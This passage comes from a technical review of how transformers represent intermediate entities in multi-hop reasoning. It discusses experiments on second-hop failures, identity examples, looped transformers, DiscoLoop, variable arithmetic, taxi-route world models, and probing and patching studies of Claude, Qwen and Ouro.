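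The state at "wife" is the same whichever relation follows, so the cause must lie in the second hop.

### What the upper layers learn

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to a mismatch between layers. When the question is "Michelle, birthplace", the lower layers find the answer, and the state at "birthplace" represents Chicago by layer 5. Layers 6 to 8 only turn that state into the output. In "Barack, wife, birthplace", the lower layers find Michelle, and layers 6 to 8 have to look up where she was born. Two-hop training questions train these layers to look up ID facts in the second hop, but never OOD facts.

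To test this account, they looked for a matrix W that predicts the last hidden state at a relation's position from the state there after an earlier layer ℓ:

h_last ≈ W·h_ℓ

They fitted W on some examples and measured its error on others. For single-step questions, the prediction from layer 5 was almost perfect. For two-hop questions, the prediction at the second relation was clearly worse from layer 5 but improved over the following layers.

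The test shows that the answer to a single-step question is already present at layer 5, but not the answer to a two-hop question. It can't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the second hop needs a nonlinear operation. If the layer 5 state at the second relation does not yet depend on the first two tokens, as Wang and colleagues found, no function of that state alone, linear or not, could predict the answer.

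Zhang and colleagues got more direct evidence by blocking attention. They stopped the relation's position from drawing on the entity's position in three consecutive layers at a time. On single-step questions, this hurt performance badly in the lower layers but had little effect in layers 6 to 8. On two-hop questions, they blocked attention from the second relation to the first. Accuracy hardly changed when they did this in the lower layers, but it fell almost to zero in layers 6 to 8.

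They then gave the upper layers the training they had lacked. They took layer 5 states for entities and relations from two-hop training questions, paired them to match each OOD fact, and fed the pairs directly into layer 6. For "Michelle, birthplace", the input was a state for "Michelle" and a state for "birthplace", and the target was "Chicago". They alternated this with standard training to preserve what the network had already learned. After 7,750 updates, accuracy on both Test-IO and Test-OO had improved substantially.

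The gain on Test-IO is not very surprising, because these inputs closely resemble the second half of a two-hop question. The gain on Test-OO is more informative about the form of the bridge entity. In Test-OO, the state for Michelle comes from an OOD fact such as "*Becoming*, author", and the extra training used no states from OOD facts. The upper layers could use this state only because it was similar enough to the states used in that training.

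### Learning each fact twice

On this account, an ordinary transformer needs two copies of a fact, one in the lower layers for the first hop and one in the upper layers for the second. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this by measuring how much networks store. They trained transformers of 250,000 to 15 million parameters on invented people, each with 17 relations to other people and four other attributes, such as a birth city. There are three ways to answer the two-hop questions:

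| Method | Storage needed, relative to one copy of the facts | What a new question requires |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise every two-hop answer | 17 | Cannot answer it |
| Look up each hop in a separate store | 2 | Each fact practised in the right hop |
| Use one store for both hops | 1 | Each fact learned in any form |

Earlier work found that transformers can store about 2 bits per parameter. Johnston and colleagues used their networks' accuracy to calculate how many bits the networks must have stored under each method. The two-store method fitted the limit best. When networks wrote out the intermediate person, their performance implied more storage than two copies would allow and was closer to what would be expected from one shared store. This evidence is indirect because the calculation tests the storage limit and the method together, and the networks reached only about 1.6 bits per parameter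 on single-step questions.

The networks also failed as the two-store method predicts. They answered new combinations, but not questions containing a fact that training had left out of the relevant hop. They failed even when this was the first hop, whereas Zhang and colleagues' network eventually learned to handle out-of-distribution first hops. Johnston and colleagues' main networks had four layers instead of eight and little spare storage, which may have prevented that later phase of learning.

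Linear probes could barely decode the intermediate person from the networks' activations, even in networks that answered new combinations. Either these networks did not represent the value in a common linear form, or the probes were trained on activations from the wrong places.

### Two kinds of agreement

So far, a consistent representation has meant that all the routes that produce b represent it in the same way. The b that the network produces can also match, or fail to match, the b that it receives as input. In "Michelle, birthplace", the network starts from the input vector for the token "Michelle", whereas in "Barack, wife, birthplace", it has to use a representation of Michelle that it computed itself.

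A network can have the first kind without the second. In Zhang and colleagues' standard network, the layer 5 state for a bridge entity had an average cosine similarity of −0.003 with the layer 1 state for the same entity's token. This mismatch is harmless for ID facts, because the upper layers have their own weights and can learn to use whatever form reaches them. It matters if the network has to reuse a lookup learned only on tokens, because the second hop then needs the fact at the right depth and the value in the form the lookup was trained on.

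In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of supplying both without changing the architecture. In the first, they trained the upper four layers on all the atomic facts after each pass through the data, feeding the token vectors straight into layer 5. In the second, they trained the lower and upper halves separately on the atomic facts and used only two-hop questions to train the whole network. The table compares these two methods with standard training and with a network whose two halves share their weights.

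| Training | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | over 80% | near 0% | near 0% |
| Upper half also trained on token vectors | about 6% | nearly 100% | about 4% |
| Each half trained separately on atomic facts | 25% | high | 15% |
| Both halves share weights | 80% | not stated | 60% |

The first intervention repaired the second hop but ruined the first hop. Zhang and colleagues think that learning the same facts in two forms interfered with the agreement among routes that Test-OI depends on, and the partial recovery in the third row supports this explanation. So an intervention that improves one kind of agreement can damage the other.

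### Examples that map an entity to itself

Another remedy changes only the training data. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained networks on first hops (a, r1) → b and second hops (b, r2) → c, but not on any two-hop questions. They then tested whether the networks could predict c from (a, r1, r2).

Nothing in these facts connects b as an output with b as an input. If we renamed every bridge entity only where it is an input, the facts would be just as easy to learn. Lin and colleagues tested for a connection by patching the state at r1 from (a, r1) into the position of b in (b, r2). On OOD questions, the network completely failed to produce c.

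Their identity bridge adds a short example for each bridge entity b, with b as both the input and the correct output. When there was only one first relation, three modern transformer designs then answered almost every two-hop question correctly. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the identity examples, accuracy closely followed the proportion left intact. The networks therefore seem to have learned the connection separately for each entity, not as a general rule that outputs and inputs with the same name are the same thing.

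To explain the effect, Lin and colleagues analysed a much simpler network in which each input token contributes one row of scores, and the output is their sum:

scores(a, r1, r2) = W_a + W_r1 + W_r2

The relation rows select a set, so r2 raises the scores of all the possible answers c. The entity rows select a member of the set. One example from the proof, ignoring offsets that are the same for every entity, has these scores:

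| Input token | Score for its own b | Score for its own c |
|---|---|---|
| b | 2 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 0.5 |

Three of the scores come directly from training. The token b must lead to b when it appears alone and to c when r2 follows, and a must lead to b when r1 follows. No training example connects a with c. Their score is 0.5 because gradient descent in this network tends to keep the nuclear norm of W (the sum of its singular values) small. A matrix's nuclear norm tends to be smaller when its rows are multiples of each other. Here the row for a is half the row for b, and the table's nuclear norm is 2.5. If the 0.5 were 0, the norm would be 2.83.

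Without identity examples, training does not push the network to map b to itself. The smallest possible norm is then 2, which the network can reach without connecting a to c. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions and with enough entities, the simple network answers every two-hop question correctly when trained with identity examples and none correctly when trained without them.

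They also point out that this solution is a shortcut, in which the network goes straight from a to c and never performs a second step on b. The shortcut is less reliable when a has several first relations that each lead to a different answer. The row for a then favours all of those answers, and the row for r1 can't reliably pick out the right one because it is the same for every a. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations rose from one to nine, in both full transformers and the simple network.

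Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay recovered much of the lost performance. With these changes, plots showed the states from (a, r1) moving towards those for the token b, which would bring the produced and received forms closer to real agreement. But the plots showed only six examples per setting and used t-SNE, which distorts distances.

### When identity examples are necessary

*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) proves that identity examples are necessary in a similarly restricted setting. The network has one simplified attention block followed by a linear layer, and it represents tokens as random perpendicular vectors. It learns N first hops (a, r1) → b and N second hops (b, r2) → c, with or without identity examples (b, r3) → b. The test input is (a, r2), and the correct output is c.

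With identity examples, the network reaches zero test error during training, provided the first hops and identity examples occur often enough. Without identity examples, it still fits all its training facts, but its test error is 1 − 1/N, the same as guessing at random among N answers.

The proof depends on how similar a and b become. The inputs (a, r1) and (b, r3) require the same output, so training gives a and b almost parallel internal features, and whatever the network learns about b then applies to a. Without identity examples, the features stay almost perpendicular. Experiments gave the same result:

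| Network | Identity examples | Cosine between a and b | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Yes | 0.91 | 100% |
| One layer | No | 0.01 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 | Yes | 0.96 | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | No | 0.02 | 0% |

This connects the two kinds of agreement. An identity example makes the token b another route to b, and the shared output brings its representation together with those of the other routes. Single-step facts likewise bring together "Barack, wife" and "*Becoming*, author", which both lead to Michelle Obama.

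The theorem doesn't show that two-hop reasoning always requires identity examples. Its training data contains no two-hop questions, and the networks of Wang and colleagues learned new combinations of ID facts from such questions without any identity examples. The theorem's test also leaves out r1, which is like counting "Chicago" as the correct answer to "Barack, birthplace". This causes no conflict in the theorem's data, where a has no r2 fact of its own. But Barack has a birthplace, so a network that treated him as similar to Michelle in this way would get his birthplace wrong.

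In both studies of identity examples, only one pair (a, r1) leads to each bridge entity, so neither shows whether the remedy works when many pairs lead to the same one. In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues trained networks on two entities that lead to the same b, then tested whether an attribute of one carried over to the other. GPT-2 transferred the attribute every time if it learned the shared b first, but only 0.7% of the time if it learned the attribute before it learned that both entities lead to b.

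### Using the same layers for both hops

A looped transformer stores each fact once and can look it up on every pass through its layers. Its first layer also has to work with both token vectors on the first pass and the network's own states on later passes, which encourages these vectors and states to become alike.

Zhang and colleagues built such a network by giving the upper four layers the same weights as the lower four. The average cosine between the layer 5 state for a bridge entity and the layer 1 state for its token rose from −0.003 to 0.81. They tested GPT-style and Llama-style versions on the artificial facts and on a set of real facts about people from Wikidata:

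| Network and data | Test-II | Test-OI | Test-IO | Test-OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, artificial | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, artificial | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

The figures in the first row are higher than the 80% and 60% that the appendix gives for shared weights. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it may be due to a deeper network, since the paper reports that looped networks with more layers did better on OOD facts.

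Accuracy on Test-OO is lower than it would be if the two OOD hops caused errors independently. For the Llama-style network on artificial facts, independent errors would give 82% (99% × 83%), but accuracy is 54%. The other three rows are 10 to 11 percentage points below the same estimate. The state from an OOD first hop may be close enough to the usual form for a second hop that the network performed during training, but not for one that it learned only from tokens.

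Kohli and colleagues found a similar benefit from looping a block of four layers. The block never learned to combine two OOD facts when it was used once. It learned to do so after about 7,000 passes through the training data when used twice, and after about 2,000 when used four times. An ordinary 8-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two loops, stayed at zero accuracy on these questions however long it trained. The looped models still needed long training, since they learned to answer these questions last.

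If each pass leaves the value in a form that the next pass can use, a looped network should be able to take more steps than it was trained to take. Kohli and colleagues trained networks on chains of up to 12 hops, and the best handled 19 hops when they ran more loops than in training. But too many loops made the answers worse, so the form that one pass produced did not exactly match the form that the next could use.

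In an earlier version of this experiment, networks seemed to handle 80 hops after training on 40, but patching showed that they were mostly inferring the answer from the last few relations. Kohli and colleagues then rebuilt the data so that each relation maps the entities one to one, which removes this shortcut.

### A readable value in the wrong form

Looping does not guarantee that the two forms match. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a looped transformer on two separate graphs, each with 500 entities and the same 50 relations. The training data included all 10,000 atomic facts and 10,000 two-hop questions, but the two-hop questions all came from the first graph. The network learned its training data perfectly, yet correctly answered only 71.1% of new questions about the first graph and 8.3% of those about the second.

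After the first loop, the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity a probability of 1.000 in both graphs, so the first loop did not cause the failure. But the average cosine similarity between the state and the entity's token vector was only 0.327 in the first graph and 0.266 in the second.

A state can be perfectly readable at such a low cosine because the logit lens only compares tokens with one another. Suppose the state has length 100 and every token vector has length 1. A cosine of 0.3 gives the right token a score of 30, while a token perpendicular to the state scores 0. After softmax, the right token has almost all the probability, even though most of the state points in other directions. The next loop receives the whole state, including the part that the lens does not measure.

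Fu and colleagues then changed the state between the two loops without any further training. At the position of the first relation, they mixed it with the vector of the token that the lens ranked highest:

h′ = (1 − α)·h + α·norm(w_top)

Here w_top is that token's vector, and norm puts it on a standard scale. With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second graph rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, accuracy on both graphs approached 100%. The network therefore already had the facts and could combine them, but the form of the state limited its accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the cosines, which differ too little between the graphs to explain the difference in accuracy by themselves.

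The intervention doesn't show which kind of agreement was missing, though. Mixing in the token vector moves the state towards the form that the first layer can use, but it also makes the states from different routes more alike, because they all receive the same vector. To separate the two effects, one could instead mix in the entity's average state across all its routes. If that worked just as well, disagreement among the routes would have been the main problem.

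Kohli and colleagues probably got different results because their data were different. They held out 5% of the facts in a single graph, so an OOD fact usually leads to an entity that is also a bridge in training questions. In Fu and colleagues' second graph, no entity is a bridge in training questions, so the new states have no practised ones to resemble. Fu and colleagues' training set also had only 2 two-hop questions for each fact in the first graph, compared with 7.2 per fact in Kohli and colleagues' study, which may be why the model had trouble even with familiar facts.

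DiscoLoop builds the correction into the architecture. Between loops, it adds a second vector to each state:

h′ = h + α·norm(Σ p(v)·w(v))

The sum runs over all tokens v, where w(v) is the token's vector and p(v) is the probability the output layer gives it. If the output layer gives Michelle a probability of 1, the added vector is the Michelle token's vector on the standard scale. The original state h remains, so the next loop can still use anything else h contains.

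On the same data, DiscoLoop reached nearly perfect accuracy on both graphs, passing 80% after about 500 passes through the training data. When the facts and questions were written as simple English sentences, it correctly answered about 95% of questions about the second graph. When the questions required three hops, it reached about 65% on the second graph, while the ordinary looped network stayed near zero.

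### What each remedy changes

These remedies solve different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Agreement among routes to b | Agreement between produced and received b | Facts available for the second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the upper layers | Relies on it | Not needed | Yes, as a second copy |
| Identity examples | Not tested | Encourages it | Through a shortcut |
| Looping | Still develops through training | Encourages it | Yes, from one store |
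| DiscoLoop | Increases it as a side effect | Supplies it directly | Yes, from one store |

None of these studies tested its remedy under path ambiguity. In all their tasks, the first inputs affect the answer only through b, so a method can safely discard them once the network has found b. In Chang and colleagues' Non-tree task, the second step also needs x2, which occupies the position where a network would normally hold b. Replacing the state at that position with the token vector for b could erase information that the answer depends on. DiscoLoop might work better because it keeps the original state alongside the token vector.

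Looping may also help less in the Non-tree task because its main advantage is letting both hops use one store of facts, and this task uses a different table at each step. A fairer test would be a factual question such as "Is Barack's wife older than he is?" The network could look up both birth years in the same store, but it would have to keep Barack available after finding Michelle.

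## Evidence from arithmetic, maps and pretrained language models

Most real tasks have regularities that the random tables in the earlier experiments lack. Addition follows rules, streets join neighbouring intersections, and ordinary text refers to the same country in thousands of ways. Representing an intermediate value in one way should be more useful in such tasks, but networks also have more ways to reach the right answer without doing so.

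### One addition circuit for numbers and variables

In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a small transformer on sums in which letters can stand for numbers. For example, the answer to "a = 42, d = 17, d + 19 =" is 36. There are 12 letters and 59 numbers, and sums wrap around after 58. The number 17 can enter a sum directly or through any of the letters, so many different inputs lead to the same value.

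The network has two attention layers, with a feed-forward block only after the second. It gives its answer at the final "=" and works in four steps:

1. In layer 1, each number in an assignment attends to the letter before it, so the state at 17 gains a marker for d.
2. In the same layer, "=" attends to the two terms of the sum, so its state also gains a marker for d.
3. In layer 2, "=" attends to the number with the matching marker, which is 17. It attends to 19 directly.
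4. Layer 2 copies both numbers into the state at "=", and the feed-forward block adds them.

The input to the feed-forward block is therefore approximately

V·e(17) + V·e(19)

where e(n) is the token vector for the number n and V is the matrix that layer 2 applies when it copies. Exoo and colleagues compared these inputs for sequences that add the same two numbers, such as "3 + 4" and "b + 4" with b = 3. The cosine similarity was close to 1, and much higher than for sequences with different sums. They also ran this part of the network alone on every pair of numbers, and it gave the right sum 99.94% of the time.

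The training data excluded about 30% of the number pairs in every form. For example, if it excluded 1 + 3, it also excluded c + 3 with c = 1. The network correctly answered 99.4% of the sums with excluded pairs, and 99.6% of the sums in which a letter appeared on a side of the plus sign where it had never appeared in training.

Shared contexts alone can't explain the result for new number pairs. Ignoring the order of the numbers wouldn't be enough either, because if the researchers removed pairs such as 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 independently, only about 70% of the missing pairs appeared in training in the opposite order. The feed-forward block represents numbers as points on waves of different frequencies. This is a known solution to this kind of addition and works for every pair, but random tables have no such solution.

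The common form of 17 is also easier to learn than a common form of Michelle would be. The token 17 is in the input, and attention copies it whichever letter stands for it. The network has to learn which position to copy from and to ignore the marker, but it doesn't have to convert vectors that it computed in different ways into one form. The experiment shows that several routes can feed one module, but it is weak evidence about values that a network has to compute. The detailed analysis also covers only one training run.

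The order of learning may matter too. The network learned to add before it learned to look up letters. Exoo and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network that can already add, the next training step mainly strengthens attention between matching markers. Training may therefore favor new routes that supply values in the form an existing circuit already uses.

### Looking for an unwritten sum in word problems

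In most word problems, the intermediate value does not appear in the text. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Aur Shalev Merin gave the looped language model Ouro-1.4B problems whose answer is a + b − c. For example, Maya has 30 stickers, receives 24 more and uses 13, so she has 41 left. The model answers without writing the intermediate sum, 54.

A probe that finds a + b in a hidden state might be reading a stored sum or computing it from copies of a and b. To see how much of the input a state contains, Shalev Merin used minimal pairs, which are prompts that differ in a single token. Each family had ten versions of one question that differed only in the last digit of one number. Merin subtracted the family's average state to remove everything the versions had in common, then used a probe to predict the digit from what was left. The table compares this method with a standard probe applied to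 one prompt at a time, using states at the last token of the prompt. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10.

| What varies | Minimal-pair probe | Standard probe |
|---|---|---|
| A number that the problem needs | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 |
| A number in an irrelevant sentence | 0.96–1.00 | 0.14–0.30 |
| A colour word in that sentence | 0.99–1.00 | 0.19–0.40 |

The digit was present almost every time, but the standard probe usually missed it. Training that probe on 5,249 different questions raised its accuracy only to 0.36. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. Even irrelevant words were detectable, so a successful probe may be detecting the inputs rather than an intermediate value.

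The copy ceiling corrects for these copies. It is the accuracy that the same probe reaches when it receives only the input digits, each coded separately. A state that contains only copies has the additive form f(a) + g(b), so a probe can exceed the ceiling only if the state combines the inputs in some way. Just before the model wrote the last digit of its answer, the probe's accuracy for a + b was 0.21 above the ceiling in one set of 7,200 problems and 0.22 above it in another set with new wording. Before the answer began, the accuracy was slightly below the ceiling in both sets.

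Accuracy above the copy ceiling doesn't show that the model computed a sum, because a generic mixture of a and b can make many combinations readable, including the useless a − b. Shalev Merin therefore wrote pairs of problems that differed only in the operation. In one version a friend gives Maya stickers, and in the other the friend takes them. The table gives the accuracy above the copy ceiling.

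| Value that the probe reads | Problem needs a + b | Problem needs a − b |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | +0.21 | +0.08 |
| a − b | +0.08 | +0.27 |

The combination of the two numbers that the problem required was more readable from the state than other combinations. The average advantage was 0.157, but simulated states with only generic mixing reached 0.14. The test also failed a check on another model, just before that model wrote the intermediate value. Random functions of the two numbers were almost perfectly readable at that point, so the correct function could hardly score higher.

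A revised test removes the copies and the answer from the states, then measures how much of the remaining variation each combination explains. The test passed its checks, and Ouro's states again followed the operation, but the needed combination explained only 0.6–0.8% of the remaining variation. Because the calculation averages over all pairs of digits with the same result, different routes share this small part to some extent.

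Even so, the state may not contain a separate intermediate sum. Since a + b equals the answer plus c, a network that already had the answer, 41, could make 54 readable by adding a copy of c, 13, to the state. No probe can distinguish this from a separate sum, because a + b and the answer plus c are always equal.

### Changing the sum inside the model

Shalev Merin then tested whether the model uses the readable value. The test clamped this value at the end of each of the first three loops, replacing the part of the state that represents a + b with the corresponding part from another problem. If the model used this part to compute its answer, the answer should change to match the substituted value.

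Clamping the part of the state for the answer itself changed the digit the model wrote to the other problem's digit in 91% of pairs. Clamping the part for a + b did so in only about 4%. That is more than the 0.3% for a random part of the same size, but far less than we would expect if the answer depended mainly on the part for a + b. In small transformers that do use an unwritten value, a similar clamp worked in 44–98% of pairs, even when its measurements were as noisy as Ouro's. However, those networks represented the value strongly, so the clamp might miss a value that a model uses but represents only weakly. Shalev Merin calls the question unresolved.

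Another experiment replaced the whole state at every token at the end of the sentence that gives b, where we might expect a running total. This had almost no effect, while replacing the state at the number b itself changed the answer in 91% of pairs. The model therefore seems to read b from the original number when a later step uses it.

These results seriously weaken claims based only on reading values from a network's states. The same study re-examined a claim by Kudo and colleagues that language models work out sub-answers only while they write their reasoning. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer directly, a standard probe read the sub-answer from the last token of the prompt with up to 58% accuracy, which seems to contradict the claim. Shalev Merin then swapped in another problem's states at the five tokens between the sub-answer's equation and the point where the model produces its answer.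 The output changed as it would if those states carried the sub-answer in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% when the state at one of the original numbers was swapped.

The model therefore did not carry the sub-answer forward by itself, although a probe could read something like it. When the final answers also differed, patching made the model give the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs, so it may weakly carry the final answer before writing it.

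### Two routes to the same intersection

Maps are a natural example of many inputs leading to one value, because a driver can reach the same intersection by many routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride lists its origin and destination, followed by directions such as "N" and "SW", and the network learns to predict the next direction.

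Once the destination is fixed, the legal ways to continue depend only on the current intersection. The compression measure tests whether the network treats two routes to it alike:

1. Choose an intersection and a destination.
2. Choose two routes of equal length that lead to the intersection.
3. Let the network generate 30 continuations after one route, using only moves with a probability above 0.01.
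4. Check that it also gives every one of those moves a probability above 0.01 after the other route.

A pair of routes scores 1 if every move passes and 0 if any move fails. Vafa and colleagues applied the measure to taxi rides and the board game Othello, and adapted it for logic puzzles about who sits where. Their 2024 results were:

| Model | Compression score |
|---|---|
| Taxi model trained on shortest routes | 0.10 |
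| Taxi model trained on near-shortest routes | 0.05 |
| Taxi model trained on random walks | 0.50 |
| Othello model trained on championship games | 0.00 |
| Othello model trained on synthetic games | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 on seating puzzles | 0.21 |

The taxi models made legal turns nearly 100% of the time, and linear probes identified the current intersection with 91–99% accuracy. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. Vafa and colleagues concluded from the low scores that the models had incoherent models of the world. The taxi models also performed poorly on detours. When the researchers replaced 75% of a model's moves with the legal turn it had rated least likely, the random-walk model completed only 51% of rides correctly and the other two completed none.

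The measure is very strict, though. If each continuation has 50 moves, the network has to pass 1,500 checks for each pair of routes. A network that failed each check independently with a probability of about 1 in 2,000 would score only 0.5. When Vafa and colleagues looked just one move ahead, the random-walk model scored 100%. We therefore can't tell from a low score whether the network represents the intersection differently after each route or makes occasional errors later on.

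### Inside the taxi model

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) averaged the random-walk model's hidden states at each intersection over many rides that passed through it. They then identified the intersection in new rides by finding the average nearest to the new hidden state. This worked 99.7% of the time at layer 18, so states from different routes to an intersection must have a substantial part in common.

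They also tested whether the model uses this common part. While the taxi was at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's average direction and added the average direction of another intersection, one move from the destination. The model's next move was correct for the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases. This happened in 8% of cases when they added the direction of a random intersection, and never without the edit. Because the added direction is an average over many rides, the result shows that the later layers can use a single representation of an intersection even after routes unrelated to that intersection.

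The compression score was low anyway. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, and 94 failed the test even though both routes in every pair led to states that matched the correct intersection. When they moved the destination farther away and left the routes unchanged, the score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, but the end states still matched in 99.8% of cases. The errors therefore seem to come mainly from the long continuations. On long rides far from the destination, the model represents its position more weakly, and similar vectors for other intersections start to interfere.

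They also added the correct intersection's direction to the state after every move. This raised the compression score from 0.524 to 0.691, which removes about a third of the shortfall. But adding the direction also makes the states from the two routes more alike, so this result doesn't show whether the original score was low because the representation was weak or because the routes disagreed. Two states can also match the same average without being identical. The direct test would exchange states between the two routes and compare the continuations. It would need to replace the states at several positions at once, because the model also uses its states from earlier intersections.

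In the taxi model, intersections with the same set of legal moves have similar vectors, so confusing them often does no immediate harm. During training, a smaller version first grouped intersections by their legal moves and only later distinguished individual intersections. Intersections with the same legal moves are equivalent one step ahead, so the first stage resembles grouping by shared contexts.

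The training data made a large difference. In the random-walk model, the averages identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, compared with 13% in the model trained on shortest routes and 17% in the one trained on near-shortest routes. Random walks pair each intersection with more continuations, which gives the network more evidence that different routes lead to the same place. However, the random-walk data contained about 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-route data, which may explain part of the gap.

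### Training a network to summarise its past

Predicting the next token gives a transformer little reason to put everything it knows into one state, because attention can always go back to earlier tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a second objective to change this. A small extra network had to predict the next hidden state from the current state and the next token, much as a recurrent network updates its state. They trained on the same random walks, for six passes through the data instead of one:

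| Training objective | Compression score | Effective number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 160.1 |
| Next eight tokens | 0.64 | 57.7 |
| Next token and next hidden states | 0.71 | 52.7 |

Longer training alone may account for most of the rise from the original 0.50. Adding the second objective raised the score only slightly more, but it cut the number of dimensions the states used to about a third. Predicting eight tokens ahead reduced the dimensions almost as much without improving the score, so using fewer dimensions doesn't guarantee that a network treats different routes alike.

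Teoh and colleagues prove that if a network meets both objectives perfectly, each of its states contains all the information needed to predict the future. This does not guarantee a unified representation, because a state that recorded the whole route would also contain enough information but would differ for every route.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports a better result for predicting several tokens ahead, which raised both the compression score and the similarity of states for routes to the same intersection on the same benchmark. The two studies' results for the score differ, so the benefit probably depends on training details.

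### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Pretrained language models also represent intermediate values when answering some two-step questions. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the company's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features (patterns of activity that the researchers can link to a concept) representing that Dallas is in Texas, then features representing that Austin is the capital of Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

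This shows that the model used its representation of Texas to find the capital. The published summary doesn't report whether the model represents Texas the same way when the question mentions Houston or describes the state without naming a city. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

*ADAG* (2026) describes very similar circuits for the Dallas question in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Researchers found these circuits by interpreting diagrams of the models' computations by hand. Both models identify the state before its capital, but this shared order of steps does not show how either model represents Texas across different questions.

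Another Anthropic experiment comes closer to testing for a common form. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active and led to a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. As in path ambiguity, the language of the question affects both the word the model reads and the word it produces, but here the second step has a regular structure. The summary does not report moving the largeness state from one language to another. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

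### One country from different descriptions

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* comes closest to testing whether a pretrained model represents a bridge entity the same way across reasoning paths. It extends the two-hop check described earlier, in which Qwen2.5-7B names the capital of a city's country without writing the country. The model answered 98% of these questions correctly, and 86% of similar questions about a person's country of birth.

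The earlier swaps replaced the whole state at the city's name. Shalev Merin then narrowed them to the directions that distinguish countries. The study calculated these from the average states of cities in 25 countries, and removed any directions that merely identify the tokens in the cities' names. The replacement states came either from other cities or from people, and the swaps covered layers 8, 12 and 16:

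| Source of the replacement | Whole state | Country directions only |
|---|---|---|
| City | 85% | 79% |
| Person | 76% | 52% |

The figures show how often the answer changed to the capital of the replacement's country. The second row matters most because the directions came entirely from cities. If the model represented a country in unrelated ways for cities and people, the part of a person's state along those directions should almost never give the right capital, but it did in about half of cases. The country directions preserved 93% of the effect of the whole state for cities and 69% for people, so some of what the model uses about a person's country probably lies in other directions.

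The test covers only 99 people and a single second step, and it doesn't compare the vectors directly. Part of the effect of the whole-state swaps could also come from later layers using the person's identity to look up the country. The restricted swap makes this less likely because it leaves out most of what identifies the person.

Hidden states for the country's own name worked even better. Inserting these whole states at the city's position in layers 4–16 changed the answer to that country's capital in 96–100% of cases. Later layers can therefore use a country given in the input in much the same place as one the model had to work out. Many of the small transformers could not do this without extra training.

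The country was also readable at the last token of the prompt, with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Replacing the state there had almost no effect through layer 20. Researchers who examined only that position could have found a clear, consistent representation of the country that the model did not use.

Models that answer directly do well on familiar geography but worse on some other problems. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 69% of two-step problems with single-digit numbers when it had to answer immediately. On a set of school word problems, Ouro-1.4B got 23% right when answering directly after four loops, compared with 75–77% in another group's test that let it write out its reasoning. We can't tell from these results whether inconsistent intermediate values caused the failures, because the researchers did not measure how consistent those values were across routes in the questions the models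 got wrong.
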